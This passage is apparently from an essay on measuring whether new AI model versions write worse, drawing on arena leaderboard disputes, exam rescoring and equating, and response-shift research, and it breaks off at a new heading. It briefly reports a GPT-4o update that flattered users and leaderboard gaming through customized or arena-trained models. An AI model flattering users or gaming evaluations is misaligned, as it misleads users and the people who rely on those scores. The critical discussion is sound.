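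LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* replied that a policy public since March 2024 let any developer test variants. It estimated that choosing the best of 50 variants added only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that this advantage would disappear as new votes came in. The estimate is plausible, because a rating based on 3,000 votes against rivals of known strength has a standard error of about 6 points, and the top-rated of 50 equally good variants would be overrated by about 14 points on average. But even 11 points is more than the gap between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. If a company chose the best-scoring of 50 variants as its old version and tested only one candidate for the new version, the new one could look worse for that reason alone.

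Private testing can also help a company find a variant that arena voters really prefer, but that variant may differ from the model it releases, as happened with Llama 4. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the version it submitted was "a customized model to optimize for human preference."

Singh and colleagues also argued that large companies could train on the data they collected from the arena. When they raised the share of arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as the judge, so the result doesn't show how much human votes would change. The objection is fair, but the experiment does show that training on arena data can make a model much better at prompts of this kind. A new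 version trained this way might get a higher arena rating while its writing elsewhere gets worse.

Both sides had interests at stake, since several of the critics worked for Cohere, which had submitted its own models, and LMArena was defending its product. The arena has since adopted some of the proposed reforms. In *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), Arena promises a public list of retired models and marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Arena still lets developers test variants privately and shares the results only with the developer, although the critics' first demand was that it publish every score.

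### Why a lower rating doesn't establish a regression

A Bradley-Terry model uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 100 points to every language model's rating would not change its predictions. Whoever computes the ratings has to set the level of the scale by some convention, such as keeping the average of all models constant. Under that convention, adding several strong models lowers the older models' ratings even though their answers haven't changed. It is therefore unsafe to compare a rating from spring with one from autumn.

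Reading both versions' ratings from the same day's leaderboard solves that problem, but the votes behind them may still come from different periods. If the old version won 60% of its contests against a rival in spring, and the new version won 55% against the same rival in autumn, the ratings would put the new version 35 points behind. But the rival may have improved under the same name, or people may have asked for more of what it does well. The autumn voters may also have been different people, or the same people with different expectations.

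Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that on May 12, 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary one-model conversations. It had been interrupting 10% of these to show answers from two randomly chosen models. The prompts in the interrupted conversations were longer and harder, and more of them involved coding. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added terms to its formula to correct for both biases.

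The second bias suggests that familiarity matters, although a model may also be better at continuing a conversation that a related model began. Arena's correction works by company, so it can't remove an advantage that one version has over another from the same company. If the old version wrote the start of a conversation, its next answer may fit better than the new version's.

Arena may also retire a model when a newer one in the same series appears, so people may seldom compare the old and new versions directly. Their relative rating then depends largely on how each did against other models.

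### What a direct match would add

In a direct match, the old and new versions answer the same prompts, and the same group of readers chooses between the answers over the same few days. The tester puts each version on the left half the time to cancel the advantage of that position. No rival model is involved, and a change in the readers or the prompts affects both versions. Exam researchers have used the same idea to compare scripts written decades apart.

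One vote on each of 800 prompts would be roughly enough to detect a 55% preference. The votes would be less independent if only a few readers cast them, but having each reader judge many pairs shows whether readers agree. A 55% preference for the old version could mean that every reader slightly prefers it, or that 55% of readers always choose it and 45% never do. In the second case, a company might do better to offer both styles than to look for a fault.

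Even a well-run comparison measures only how often readers prefer a version, not how much better it is. Suppose the new version's answers are 0.3 points better on a ten-point scale nine times out of ten, and 5 points worse the tenth time because they break down into nonsense. If readers always notice the difference, the new version wins 90% of the votes, yet its average quality has fallen by 0.23 points. Readers should also say how large the difference is, or score each answer separately. Choosing between two answers also doesn't show whether both are bad.

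### One exchange and long use

An arena voter usually judges a single answer, and some faults don't show in one answer. If a version ends three in ten answers with the same sort of flourish, a voter sees it at most once and may find it charming, but someone who reads 20 answers a day sees it about six times and may tire of it. Errors can also come to light after the vote, when a colleague checks a report or the city council fails to understand a letter.

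The preference for a very positive tone may be an example of this. Warmth is pleasant in one reply, but constant enthusiasm could become tiresome or make praise worthless. The GPT-4o update did well in its A/B test before users objected to its flattery.

Since June 2026, Arena has also ranked models on longer tasks by what users do, such as downloading a file, asking for another attempt or correcting the model. These actions show better than a quick vote whether an answer was useful, but a user may download a report because its figures are right and still dislike its prose.

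A more direct test would randomly assign volunteers to the old or new version for a month of ordinary work, without telling them which they had. They would rate its writing in the first and fourth weeks. If the new version were rated higher than the old in the first week but lower in the fourth, a side-by-side comparison of single answers would have favoured the version that people liked less after a month of use.

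## Rescoring old outputs to hold the standard fixed

A direct comparison shows which version today's readers prefer. It can't explain why a company's scores were higher last year than this year, because last year's readers may have been more lenient. Testing programmes that report essay scores every year have the same problem, and many address it by having this year's raters rescore some of last year's papers.

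### Anchor papers and trend scoring

Supervisors check raters during a scoring session using papers that experts have already scored. These papers can also serve as anchor papers from one year to the next. Measurement Incorporated used such papers to track how severely its raters scored over three years of testing.

In *trend scoring*, this year's raters rescore a larger sample of ordinary papers from an earlier year, and the programme compares the new marks with the old ones (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025, *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*). The papers haven't changed, so if their average mark falls by more than chance would explain, the raters have become stricter.

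The National Assessment of Educational Progress, which tests samples of American students, used both methods when it scored writing in 1998 and 1999 (National Center for Education Statistics, *NAEP 1999 Long-Term Trend Technical Analysis Report*, 2005). A team of 10 to 12 scorers trained on the same packet of papers that scorers had used in 1988. They then scored a sample of 1988 papers, and the scoring director compared their marks with the original ones before letting them start on the new papers. Mixed in with the new papers were 350 responses from 1988 and 250 from 1996, which the team rescored after staff had covered up any old marks. Every day, a supervisor checked whether the new marks on these old responses differed from the original ones by more than chance would explain.

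The choice of papers to rescore can bias the comparison. Some programmes take an equal number from each score level, to include very good and very bad papers. Suppose last year's papers averaged 4.2 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the programme picks equal numbers at each score, so that the sample's original marks average 3.0. Many of the papers with low marks got them partly because they drew a harsh rater. If the reliability of a single mark is .6, a new panel with exactly the same standards would be expected to give the sample an average of 4.2 + 0.6 × (3.0 − 4.2), or about 3.5. The new panel would therefore look about half a point more lenient than last year's.

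*Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (2022) shows that the usual statistics for comparing old and new marks can mislead. Reweighting the sample corrects their expected values, but the usual margins of error may still be wrong. A tester with a large archive can avoid the problem by rescoring a random sample.

### Adjusting scores for the shift

Once a testing programme finds that its raters have changed, it can adjust the new scores to mean the same as the old ones, which psychometricians call *equating*. In *Equating a Mixed-Format Test With and Without Constructed-Response Anchor Items*, Liao, Wang and Cao (2019) tested several equating methods at ETS, a large American testing organisation. They used a licensing exam for people entering the education profession, with 80 multiple-choice questions and seven written answers that made up only 30% of the total score.

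ETS had given two forms of the exam, A and B, a second time without changing the questions. For each form, Liao and colleagues took the answers of about 500 people from the first sitting and mixed them with those from the second, and the new scorers marked them all. The average totals, out of about 114 points, were as follows:

| Form | First group, original scorers | First group, new scorers | Second group, new scorers |
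|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85.2 | 84.3 | 83.8 |
| B | 81.2 | 82.0 | 82.9 |

The programme's scorers became stricter on one form of the exam and more lenient on another. On Form A, the second group appeared to do 1.4 points worse than the first, but stricter scoring accounted for about 0.8 of that. On Form B, the second group appeared to do 1.7 points better, and more lenient scoring accounted for about 0.7.

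The scorers hadn't shifted evenly. On Form A they had become stricter mainly with average answers, and on Form B more lenient mainly with weak ones. Liao and colleagues therefore matched scores by rank instead of adding a fixed amount, such as 0.8 on Form A, to every new score. For example, if 30% of the rescored group got 80 or less from the new scorers, and 30% of the same group had got 81 or less from the original scorers, a new score of 80 counts as 81.

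They used this adjustment as the standard for judging cheaper methods. An error of half a point is large for this exam because it tends to change the score a candidate receives. With no rescoring, the typical error was 0.91 points on Form A and 0.75 on Form B. When one scorer, rather than two, rescored each old answer, the error fell to between 0.27 and 0.41, so a programme can halve the cost of rescoring and lose little accuracy.

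These errors would have changed few pass-or-fail decisions. Even without rescoring, at least 97% of decisions matched those from the full method. But Liao and colleagues warn that several small shifts in the same direction could change the passing standard substantially.

Another method estimated the difference between the groups from the multiple-choice questions alone, which need no raters. Its errors were 0.73 to 0.93 points. The method assumes that the groups differ as much in written work as they do in multiple-choice skills. That assumption would be much riskier for language models, since a company may improve a model's results in mathematics and coding while its prose gets worse.

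An earlier ETS study of written answers, *Investigating the Effectiveness of Equating Designs for Constructed-Response Tests in Large-Scale Assessments* (Kim, Walker and McHale, 2010), also found that repeating questions without rescoring the old answers gave by far the largest bias. Using multiple-choice questions gave the next largest. A company that gives two model versions the same prompts but compares this year's ratings with last year's is using the design with the largest bias.

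### When the test itself changes

Rescoring corrects for a change in the raters, but scores can also fall because of a change in the test. In 1986, the national assessment's reading scores fell substantially for 9- and 17-year-olds and rose slightly for 13-year-olds (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, 1988). This was apparently the first abnormal result in the programme's 18 years, and it delayed publication by at least four months (Rothman, *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts*, 1988).

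Officials doubted that the drop was real, so they published the 1986 results without comparing them with earlier years and agreed to use the 1988 assessment to check (Education Week, 1990). Zwick (1992), who worked on the investigation, attributes part of the drop to changes in the order and context of the questions. The programme became much more cautious about making changes that seem trivial, and keeping the measure the same is the safest approach for anyone who wants to measure change.

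The officials were right to be suspicious, but they also had good reason to worry that their suspicion made the assessment less useful. One person quoted by Education Week (1988) complained that if people look for other explanations whenever a result is surprising, the assessment isn't "doing us much good". A company could fall into a similar habit with its writing tests, accepting every improvement and investigating only the declines. To avoid this, it could decide in advance which checks to run and apply them to good results too.

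But a test that never changes goes out of date. The national assessment therefore runs two programmes, one that follows current teaching and one that has repeated the same booklets for years to measure trends. When the trend programme had to change its format in 2004, it gave some students the old format and others the new one, according to the National Center for Education Statistics' *How Were the NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments Developed?* A company could likewise keep one fixed set of writing prompts for comparing versions and another that follows what users currently ask for. If it rewrote its rating instructions, it could have raters score the same texts under both the old and new wording.

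### Why the writing trend ended

The national assessment's writing trend test failed even though it repeated its prompts and checked its raters. The National Center for Education Statistics says the governing board discontinued it in 1999 "for technical reasons". According to the technical report, analysts completed their work on the 1999 writing data, but the board required them not to report the results.

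Officials gave fuller reasons to the press in March 2000, when the board voted to withhold the 1999 results and remove those from 1994 and 1996 from its website. Gary Phillips, the acting commissioner of education statistics, told Education Week (2000) that he had lost confidence in the data. ETS, which produced the test, had found errors in the statistical model that put scores from different years on one scale. Officials blamed the errors mainly on the small number of writing tasks, only six in each grade. The results "bounced around too much to be reliable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nationwide Writing Skills Test Deemed Unreliable*. Eighth-graders' scores, for example, had jumped in 1992 for no known reason and dropped again in 1994.

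About 11,000 students took the test each time, but their essays covered only six topics. A comparison of model versions on six prompts has the same limitation, however many outputs are collected. With the earlier illustrative component of .20 for version by prompt, that source alone would give the difference between two versions a standard error of .26 with six prompts and .14 with 20, the number in the newer national writing test.

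### Comparing exam scripts from different decades

Researchers can also ask today's experts to compare old and new work directly, without using the original marks. Jones, Wheadon and colleagues did this in *Fifty years of A-level mathematics* to find out whether standards had fallen in the A-level, an exam pupils in England take before university. They obtained 66 scripts from 1964, 1968, 1996 and 2012, all securely within grade A, B or E (the lowest pass). Twenty doctoral students in mathematics made 5,000 comparisons between answers to individual questions, each time judging which pupil was the better mathematician.

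In an earlier study of this kind, the judges had guessed its purpose, so their beliefs about falling standards may have influenced their judgments. Jones and colleagues therefore had all the questions typeset again and had one researcher copy out all the answers, so that the judges couldn't tell their age from the print or handwriting. When they questioned the judges afterwards, none had guessed the study's purpose.

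The judges rated scripts that earned a B in 1996 or 2012 about as highly as scripts that earned an E in the 1960s. They found no decline between 1996 and 2012. They rated the 2012 scripts slightly higher, but the difference was well within the margin of error.

Jones and colleagues also checked whether easy questions made candidates look better by letting them give complete answers. They wrote perfect answers to all the questions and had 18 of the judges compare them. The judges still preferred the answers to the 1960s questions, so the older candidates had not done better because their questions were easier. But this result also suggests that the judges gave credit for harder questions, so the study can't separate how able the candidates were from how hard the exam was. That may not matter for the standard of an exam, which includes its difficulty. It would matter when comparing two model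 versions, but a tester can avoid the problem by giving both the same prompts.

A deeper limitation is that the judges applied present-day values. Mathematicians in 1964 might have admired different things, and nobody can ask them to judge the scripts from 2012. An older study had the same problem. Its examiners marked scripts from 1963 by the criteria of 1973, and so ignored some things that the earlier candidates had done well but the newer syllabus no longer rewarded. Some scholars conclude that no objective comparison over time is possible. Jones and colleagues accept that their findings describe how the scripts look by today's standards. That seems right, and the findings are still worth knowing.

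### Splitting a drop between raters and texts

Suppose a company's panel scored the old version of its model last year on a scale from 1 to 5, and its answers averaged 4.2. This year, a panel scores the new version's answers to the same prompts, and they average 3.7. The company saved the old answers and mixes them in with the new ones, and this year's panel gives the old answers an average of 3.9.

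| | Last year's panel | This year's panel |
|---|---|---|
| Old version's texts | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| New version's texts | missing | 3.7 |

The prompts are the same throughout, so the drop of 0.5 has only two parts, apart from error:

- change in the raters = 3.9 − 4.2 = −0.3
- change in the texts = 3.7 − 3.9 = −0.2

More than half of the apparent decline comes from stricter raters. The new texts still seem worse, but by 0.2 instead of 0.5.

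The estimate for the texts doesn't use last year's score of 4.2. If the company only wants to know whether the new version is worse by today's standard, it needs the old texts but not the old marks. The old marks show how the raters have changed, and therefore how much of the drop is due to that change.

Both parts are uncertain. With 200 prompts split among ten raters, as in the best of the earlier designs, the standard error for the texts is 0.11. The 95% confidence interval for the change of −0.2 runs from about −0.42 to +0.02, so the company couldn't quite rule out that the versions are equally good. Doubling both the prompts and the raters would reduce the standard error to about 0.08, and if the true drop were 0.2, the interval would usually exclude zero.

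The change in the raters is harder to estimate precisely. If this year's panel has ten different people, and rater severity has a variance of .10 as before, the standard error of the −0.3 is about .17. Part of the shift may be due to chance in which ten people the company hired.

### The missing score

Testing for a decline by last year's standard would require raters to score this year's texts as they would have scored them last year. Rehiring the same raters wouldn't achieve this, because they have spent another year reading AI prose.

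The usual solution is to assume that the raters became equally strict with both versions. On that assumption, last year's panel would have given the new texts 3.7 + 0.3, or 4.0, which is again 0.2 below the old version's score. But the answer changes if the panel's shift was larger or smaller for the new texts:

| Shift in this year's panel on the new texts | Score last year's panel would have given | Change in the texts by last year's standard |
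|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 3.8 | −0.4 |
| −0.3 | 4.0 | −0.2 |
| −0.5 | 4.2 | 0.0 |

A shift of −0.5 could easily arise if readers had tired of a mannerism that the new version uses more often. Suppose a quarter of the old texts end with a slogan, and on rescoring those texts lose 0.6 points while the others lose 0.2, for an average loss of 0.3. If three-quarters of the new version's texts end with a slogan, their expected loss is 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2, or 0.5. Last year's panel would then have given the new texts 4.2, and by its standard the new version would be no worse than the old one.

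A company with old marks for individual texts can therefore partly test the assumption by checking whether the raters' shift was the same for different kinds of old text. The ETS results suggest it often won't be, since those scorers' shifts depended on the quality of the answer. But the check works only for features that someone thinks to look for and that some of the old texts contain, so it can't cover a habit that first appears in the new version.

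Another way to approximate last year's panel is to train new raters on last year's benchmark papers, as the national assessment did with its 1988 packet. This should work reasonably well for qualities a rubric can describe, such as clarity. It is less likely to make new raters as tolerant of slogans as last year's raters were.

A tester can hold the standard fixed more literally by storing the judge model. If the judge is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download it, the tester can keep a copy and run it on both versions' texts a year later. A judge that runs on a company's servers may change in the meantime. The tester must also save the judge's instructions, settings and software and, before comparing the versions, should rescore some old texts to check that the marks haven't changed.

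Such a judge can fill the missing cell only with its own score, not the human panel's. Suppose it gives the old texts 4.1 and the new ones 3.9. That gap of 0.2 matches the panel's, which somewhat supports the assumption that the panel became equally strict with both versions. If the judge gives both sets 4.1, the panel may have come to dislike something about the new version, or the judge may be failing to detect a real fault.

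To bring the judge closer to the human panel, the tester could adjust it using last year's texts and marks until it predicts the panel's scores, then test it on texts held out from the adjustment. The judge's scores for the new texts would then estimate what last year's panel would have given them. This estimate is useful, but it will be least reliable where the new version writes in ways that last year's panel rarely saw, and complaints are often about that writing.

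### What to save and what to hide

None of this is possible if nobody kept the old texts. Jones and colleagues found no scripts from the 1970s and 1980s in the official archive, so they couldn't tell when between 1968 and 1996 the decline had happened. A company or outside tester should save the following for each version:

- several complete answers to each prompt, with their formatting
- the full prompt, including the system prompt and any earlier conversation
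- the exact model version, the date, the reasoning effort and other settings
- each rater's score for each text, along with the instructions and the order in which the rater saw the texts

The scores belong in a separate file from the outputs, so that raters don't see the old scores when they rescore. The national assessment had to cover up the old marks in its 1988 booklets, but by 1996 scorers no longer wrote marks in the booklets.

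Hiding which version wrote a text is harder. Jones and colleagues could copy out the old answers because handwriting has nothing to do with mathematics, but rewriting an AI answer to remove its mannerisms would remove part of what the raters are supposed to judge. The tester can show all the texts in the same typeface and leave out prompts whose answers mention recent events. Adding texts by other models would make it less obvious that the study compares two versions. After scoring, the tester can ask raters to guess which version wrote each text. If those who usually guess right report a much larger decline than those who can't tell, expectations may be affecting their scores, although readers who notice style may also be better at noticing faults.

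After a company retires a model, outsiders can't get new answers from it, so they can test it only on prompts whose answers were archived. The archive should therefore include many kinds of writing, even those that nobody is complaining about yet. Open-weight models avoid this problem because testers can keep running them.

Prompts can also become unusable. Liao and colleagues note that people who take an exam tend to remember a simple essay question, which gives later candidates an unfair advantage if it is reused. If a company publishes its test prompts, the next version may have trained on them, so its answers could improve only on those prompts. The tester should keep most of the prompts private and check that the new version doesn't do unusually well on the published ones.

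If a tester rescores only the previous version's texts with each new version and adds up the changes, the errors add up too. After five updates, with the same illustrative figures and a new panel each time, the standard error of the total would be about .21, compared with .11 for rescoring the first version's texts alongside the latest ones. The national assessment's scorers rescored papers from both 1988 and 1996, so they could check their standard against a distant year as well as a recent one.

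## Measuring a change in readers' expectations

When this year's readers give last year's outputs lower marks than last year's readers did, standards have risen, but we can't tell why from the marks. Many people now read AI prose every day, and they may be tired of it. If so, complaints could grow even when a new version writes as well as the old one.

### The case that readers have changed

A pseudonymous OpenAI researcher called roon proposed this explanation in July 2026, in a post quoted in thezvi's *AI #176 Part 1*. Roon argued that language models' writing styles are "basically fine" and had been no better before, but people use the models so much that the mannerisms annoy them. As evidence, roon said that nobody had objected to Claude's vocabulary six months earlier, when people preferred it to the GPT models' style. Everyone in the computer industry then started using Claude heavily,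 roon said, and grew irritated with it.

The argument that readers' expectations have changed is a good one, because a single cause would explain complaints about two rival companies' models. It would also explain why some people complain while others notice nothing. For example, an old friend of thezvi recommended an obviously AI-written article and said it had never occurred to him that AI might have written it.

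Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, argued that if you could show almost any recent model output to yourself five years ago and say that your future teenage child had written it, you would be ecstatic. He concluded that slop (a popular word for low-quality AI text) is what is common, not what is bad. But his thought experiment changes two things at once, because the earlier self has read no AI prose and also believes the writer is a teenager, from whom people expect less.

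Some replies disputed roon's evidence. A user called janus pointed out that Claude's style had been quite different six months earlier, though just as likely to annoy. Both the texts and the readers had changed, so we can't tell from the rise in complaints which was responsible. Chase Brower replied that he talks to certain people much more than to Claude and their mannerisms don't bother him, so the problem must be the models' "extremely collapsed" prose. His comparison is imperfect because a friend's favourite phrases don't also turn up in emails from strangers.

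Roon also wrote that models would need a "superhumanly diverse" way of speaking to avoid becoming grating, so Roon and Brower both think the models' range is too narrow for how much people use them. They disagree about whether it is narrower than one person's range, and counting phrases could help settle that.

*Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence against Ball's claim that slop is merely common. People marked passages as slop, and their judgments were somewhat subjective but correlated with qualities such as coherence and relevance. A text can't become incoherent just because many others are like it. However, part of this correlation could be a halo effect, if readers who dislike a style also rate it as less coherent.

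### Response shift

Psychologists had a similar problem when they asked people to rate themselves before and after training. A *response shift* is a change in a person's internal standard that makes the earlier and later ratings incomparable. George Howard and his colleagues introduced the term in 1979 after evaluating an Air Force communication skills course meant to make people less dogmatic. *A Review of the Retrospective Pretest* (Nimon and Allen, 2007) reports that participants rated themselves as more dogmatic after the course than before it. In interviews, they said the course had changed their view of how dogmatic they had been at the start.

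Howard's team then repeated the course with two groups. Members of the first rated themselves before and after the course, as is usual, and reported no change. Members of the second gave both ratings at the end, judging their earlier selves by their new standard, and 71% reported becoming less dogmatic. People who give both ratings at once may feel obliged to report progress, so this result doesn't settle the question by itself. But in a later study of assertiveness training, the researchers also scored how participants responded to taped situations. These scores agreed better with the retrospective ratings of change than with the usual ones.

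Mirjam Sprangers and Carolyn Schwartz later distinguished three kinds of response shift in patients' ratings of their health. Vanier, Oort and colleagues (2021), in *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, give an example of each, and each has a counterpart among readers of AI prose:

- **Recalibration** is a change in what the numbers mean. A patient who rates back pain at 5 out of 10 may rate the same pain at 3 after experiencing the far worse pain of a kidney stone. A reader who gave a clear but plain email 8 out of 10 may give it 6 after a month with a model that writes better ones.
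- **Reprioritization** is a change in how much each quality matters. After a disabling car crash, friendships may matter more to someone's quality of life than physical fitness. Suppose an answer scores 9 for accuracy and 4 for voice. A reader who gives accuracy 70% of the weight rates it 7.5 overall. If the reader comes to take accuracy for granted and gives it only 40%, the rating falls to 6.0.
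- **Reconceptualization** is a change in what the quality itself means. After a depression, a patient may count exhaustion as part of mental health. A reader may once have thought that good writing meant polished sentences, but now think that it must also show that somebody took trouble over it.

These changes can be hard to separate. *Response shifting*, a review of 14 interview-based studies of patients, found that changed priorities and changed meanings often occurred together. Recalibration was linked to prior expectations and to comparisons with earlier health or with people in worse health. Readers may likewise compare a new version with an older one, a rival, or what the company promised at launch.

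Whether a lower rating counts as a response shift depends on the target construct, which is what the ratings are meant to measure. Vanier and colleagues define response shift as any observed change that isn't fully explained by a change in the target construct. If a company wants to measure clarity, and users lower their ratings because they now care more about voice, that is a response shift. If it wants to measure how well the model satisfies its users, the same drop reflects a real loss of satisfaction.

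Random assignment doesn't remove the problem. Howard (1980), in *Response-Shift Bias*, warned that even true experiments can give invalid results if the treatment changes the standard people use to rate themselves. Similarly, in the month-long trial of an old and a new version suggested earlier, the two groups might be using different standards by the fourth week because they had read different prose. Having both groups also rate the same saved texts in the first and fourth weeks would show whether that had happened.

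### How a better best example lowers the other ratings

Recalibration can follow a fairly regular pattern. In range-frequency theory, which the psychologist Allen Parducci developed from experiments on judgments of weights, squares and other simple stimuli, a rating depends on what else the person has recently experienced. Parducci, in *Contextual Skewing and Overall Mean Judgment*, gives the formula

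**J = wR + (1 − w)F**

where J is the judgment on a scale from 0 to 1. R is the item's position in the range between the worst and best items, F is its rank as a proportion, and w is the weight on the range, which Parducci sets at one half in his examples.

Suppose a reader has recently seen seven texts with qualities of 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80 on some fixed scale. The text at 70 is five-sixths of the way up the range and better than five of the six others, so R and F are both .83. On a rating scale from 1 to 7, it gets 6. If a text of quality 120 replaces the best one, the text at 70 keeps its rank but is only halfway up the range, so J falls to .67 and its rating falls to 5. The average rating of all seven texts falls from 4.0 to about 3.6, although their average quality has risen.

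Parducci tested how context affects satisfaction by having two groups turn over cards to win small sums and rate their satisfaction from 1 to 7. Both groups won 14 cents on average. One group's winnings ranged from 1 to 21 cents, with large sums the most common, and its average rating was 4.5. The other group's ranged from 7 to 27 cents, with small sums the most common, and its average rating was 3.4. Parducci also calculated that replacing half of the first group's 21-cent prizes with 30-cent ones would lower its average rating to 4.0, because every other prize would look worse beside the new maximum.

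A few brilliant answers could therefore make users less satisfied with a model's ordinary ones. But nobody seems to have tested the theory on AI prose, and it explains only part of what roon describes. In the formula, a better text always gets a higher rating than a worse one read in the same context, so this kind of recalibration can't make a reader prefer the worse of two texts, though fatigue with a mannerism could.

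### Asking readers to rate the past again

Howard's retrospective rating is now usually called a *then-test*. Researchers ask people to judge their earlier state again by their present standard, not to remember the number they gave. McPhail and Haines (2010), in *Response shift, recall bias and their effect on measuring change*, added another question to check memory, asking patients what rating they thought they had given at the time. A study of two model versions could use the same questions, with answers such as these:

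| Question | When asked | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| How good is the old version's writing? | Spring | 8 |
| How good is the new version's writing? | Autumn | 5 |
| By your present standard, how good was the old version's writing in spring? | Autumn | 6 |
| What rating did you give it in spring? | Autumn | 7 |

The calculation then goes as follows:

1. The usual comparison gives a change of 5 − 8 = −3.
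2. The then-test gives a change of 5 − 6 = −1. It attributes the other two points to a stricter standard.
3. The reader remembers giving 7 instead of 8, an error of 7 − 8 = −1.
4. Adding that error to the then-test's result gives −2. On this estimate, the writing got two points worse and the reader's standard became one point stricter.

McPhail and Haines tried this with 101 older hospital patients, who rated their health from 0 to 100 on admission and again before discharge. The average improvement was 9.3 points by the usual comparison and 26.7 by the then-test. After the correction for memory, it was 11.0. McPhail and Haines concluded that much of the disagreement between the two methods came from faulty recall.

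That conclusion is uncertain because patients answered the memory question immediately after the then-test and may have repeated their answer. Their average answers to the two questions were nearly the same, 47.5 and 45.7, although their actual average on admission had been 63.2. If people repeat their then-test answer, the two figures cancel, and the "corrected" change must equal the usual one. In the example above, a reader who answered 6 to both questions would get a corrected change of −3. In a course on helping skills, by contrast, Howard's team found that students remembered their original ratings almost exactly but still gave different retrospective ones.

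Interviews have revealed more problems with the method. Taminiau-Bloem, Schwartz and colleagues (2015), in *Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases*, had 24 cancer patients think aloud as they answered questions before and after radiotherapy. Patients considered the right period and described it as they had originally in only 60 of 162 then-test answers. One man, asked about the week before his first interview, described his life before he had cancer. Patients also did not reason more consistently between the two questionnaires they answered on the same day, although the then-test assumes they do.

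People may also infer the past from their beliefs about how things have changed. A reader who believes that models used to write better may rate GPT-4.5 generously in retrospect for that reason alone. *Does Recalibration Response Shift Alter Perceived Treatment Effects in Patient-Reported Outcomes*, a study of patients after knee surgery, notes that no valid method yet separates recall errors from a changed standard. The study counted only shifts of at least 10 points out of 100 as meaningful. That threshold reduces false alarms, but a consistent memory error can easily exceed it.

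Someone testing AI prose has a big advantage over these researchers, because readers can reread old texts, while patients can only remember their past pain. If the tester saved the texts, readers should rate them again instead of relying on memory. The then-test is better kept for things that can't be saved, such as how tiring a version was to work with over several months.

### Anchoring vignettes

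Another way to measure a person's standard is to have them rate a fixed example on the same scale. King, Murray and colleagues did this in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (2004) with *anchoring vignettes*, short descriptions of imaginary people. They asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them, then asked the same question about five imaginary people who lacked clean drinking water. One was Moses, who can't vote, thinks nobody in government cares, and suffers in silence.

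In the raw answers, the Mexican respondents reported having less say than the Chinese respondents did, although Mexican voters had recently removed their ruling party in a free election. Comparing each person's answer with their ratings of the vignettes reversed the result. About 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own say below Moses's. The respondents came from only a few provinces in each country, but the example shows how misleading raw ratings can be.

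King and colleagues illustrate the correction with a simple formula. If a person rates a low vignette z₁, a high vignette z₂ and their own situation y, the corrected value is

**(y − z₁) / (z₂ − z₁)**

For AI prose, the low vignette might describe an assistant whose answers are correct but whose sentences often need a second reading. The high one might describe an assistant whose answers are clear at first reading. Suppose two readers rate both vignettes and the writing of the model they use, on a scale from 1 to 10:

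| | Low vignette | High vignette | Model | Corrected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both readers, spring, old version | 3 | 8 | 7 | .80 |
| Reader A, autumn, new version | 2 | 7 | 6 | .80 |
| Reader B, autumn, new version | 3 | 8 | 6 | .60 |

Both readers lowered the model's rating by one point. Reader A also lowered the ratings of both vignettes by one point, so only Reader A's standard changed. Reader B's standard stayed the same, so the new version is worse by that standard.

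King and colleagues also offer a method that requires fewer assumptions. It records only whether a rating is below, equal to, between or above the vignette ratings. With two vignettes, it would miss Reader B's decline, because the model's rating lies between theirs in both seasons. More vignettes would help, and King and colleagues usually used five to seven.

The correction depends on two assumptions. *Response consistency* means that people use the scale the same way for the vignettes as for the thing being measured. It fails if a reader who pays for a model judges that model more harshly than an imaginary one. *Vignette equivalence* means that everyone understands the level described in a vignette the same way. Comparing the same readers over time also requires that their understanding of that level hasn't changed. *Promises and Pitfalls of Anchoring Vignettes in Health Survey Research*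 (Grol-Prokopczyk, Verdes-Tennant and colleagues, 2015) points out that many vignettes already in surveys had never been formally checked against these assumptions.

Fatigue with mannerisms makes vignette equivalence especially doubtful. Suppose the high vignette adds that the assistant ends its answers with a neat slogan. A reader may find that charming in spring but, after seeing hundreds of slogans, rate the vignette lower in autumn. The correction would then remove the reader's irritation with slogans from the model's score. If the vignette doesn't mention slogans, the irritation will remain in the score. The tester should therefore choose the vignettes deliberately, because the choice helps decide whether fatigue counts against the model.

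### What exposure does to readers

Experience with AI text seems to change what people notice. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired people to label 300 English articles as written by a human or by AI. Those who often used language models for writing were very good at this without special training. The majority vote of five of them was wrong about only one article. They relied heavily on particular words, but also noticed more complex patterns.

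This result fits the exposure hypothesis, since a reader has to notice a mannerism before tiring of it, but readers can recognise a style without disliking it. The study also compared different people rather than the same people before and after they became heavy users, so differences in the readers' training could produce a similar gap. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, for instance, found that trained writers liked prompted AI prose less than other readers did.

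People may also dislike AI prose in general while liking particular pieces of it. In a pilot study for *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), 20 researchers in language technology compared human texts with versions a model had improved. They tended to favour the model's versions for clarity but were generally negative about AI writing. They may have been tired of reading so much of it, or they may have objected to it on principle.

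No published study seems to have tracked how the same readers rate AI prose as they read more of it. Such a study would be fairly easy to run. A researcher could recruit people who rarely read AI text and randomly assign half of them to read 20 AI answers a day for a month, while the others read human prose. Everyone would rate the same saved answers before and after the month, some with a common mannerism and some with it edited out.

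Suppose the AI group's ratings fell by 0.8 points for answers with the mannerism and 0.2 for those with it edited out, while the other group's fell by 0.2 for both. Exposure would then have lowered ratings for the mannerism by 0.6 points. If the AI group's ratings instead fell equally for both kinds of answer, its readers would have become stricter in general or tired of something the editing had left in.

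### One answer or a thousand

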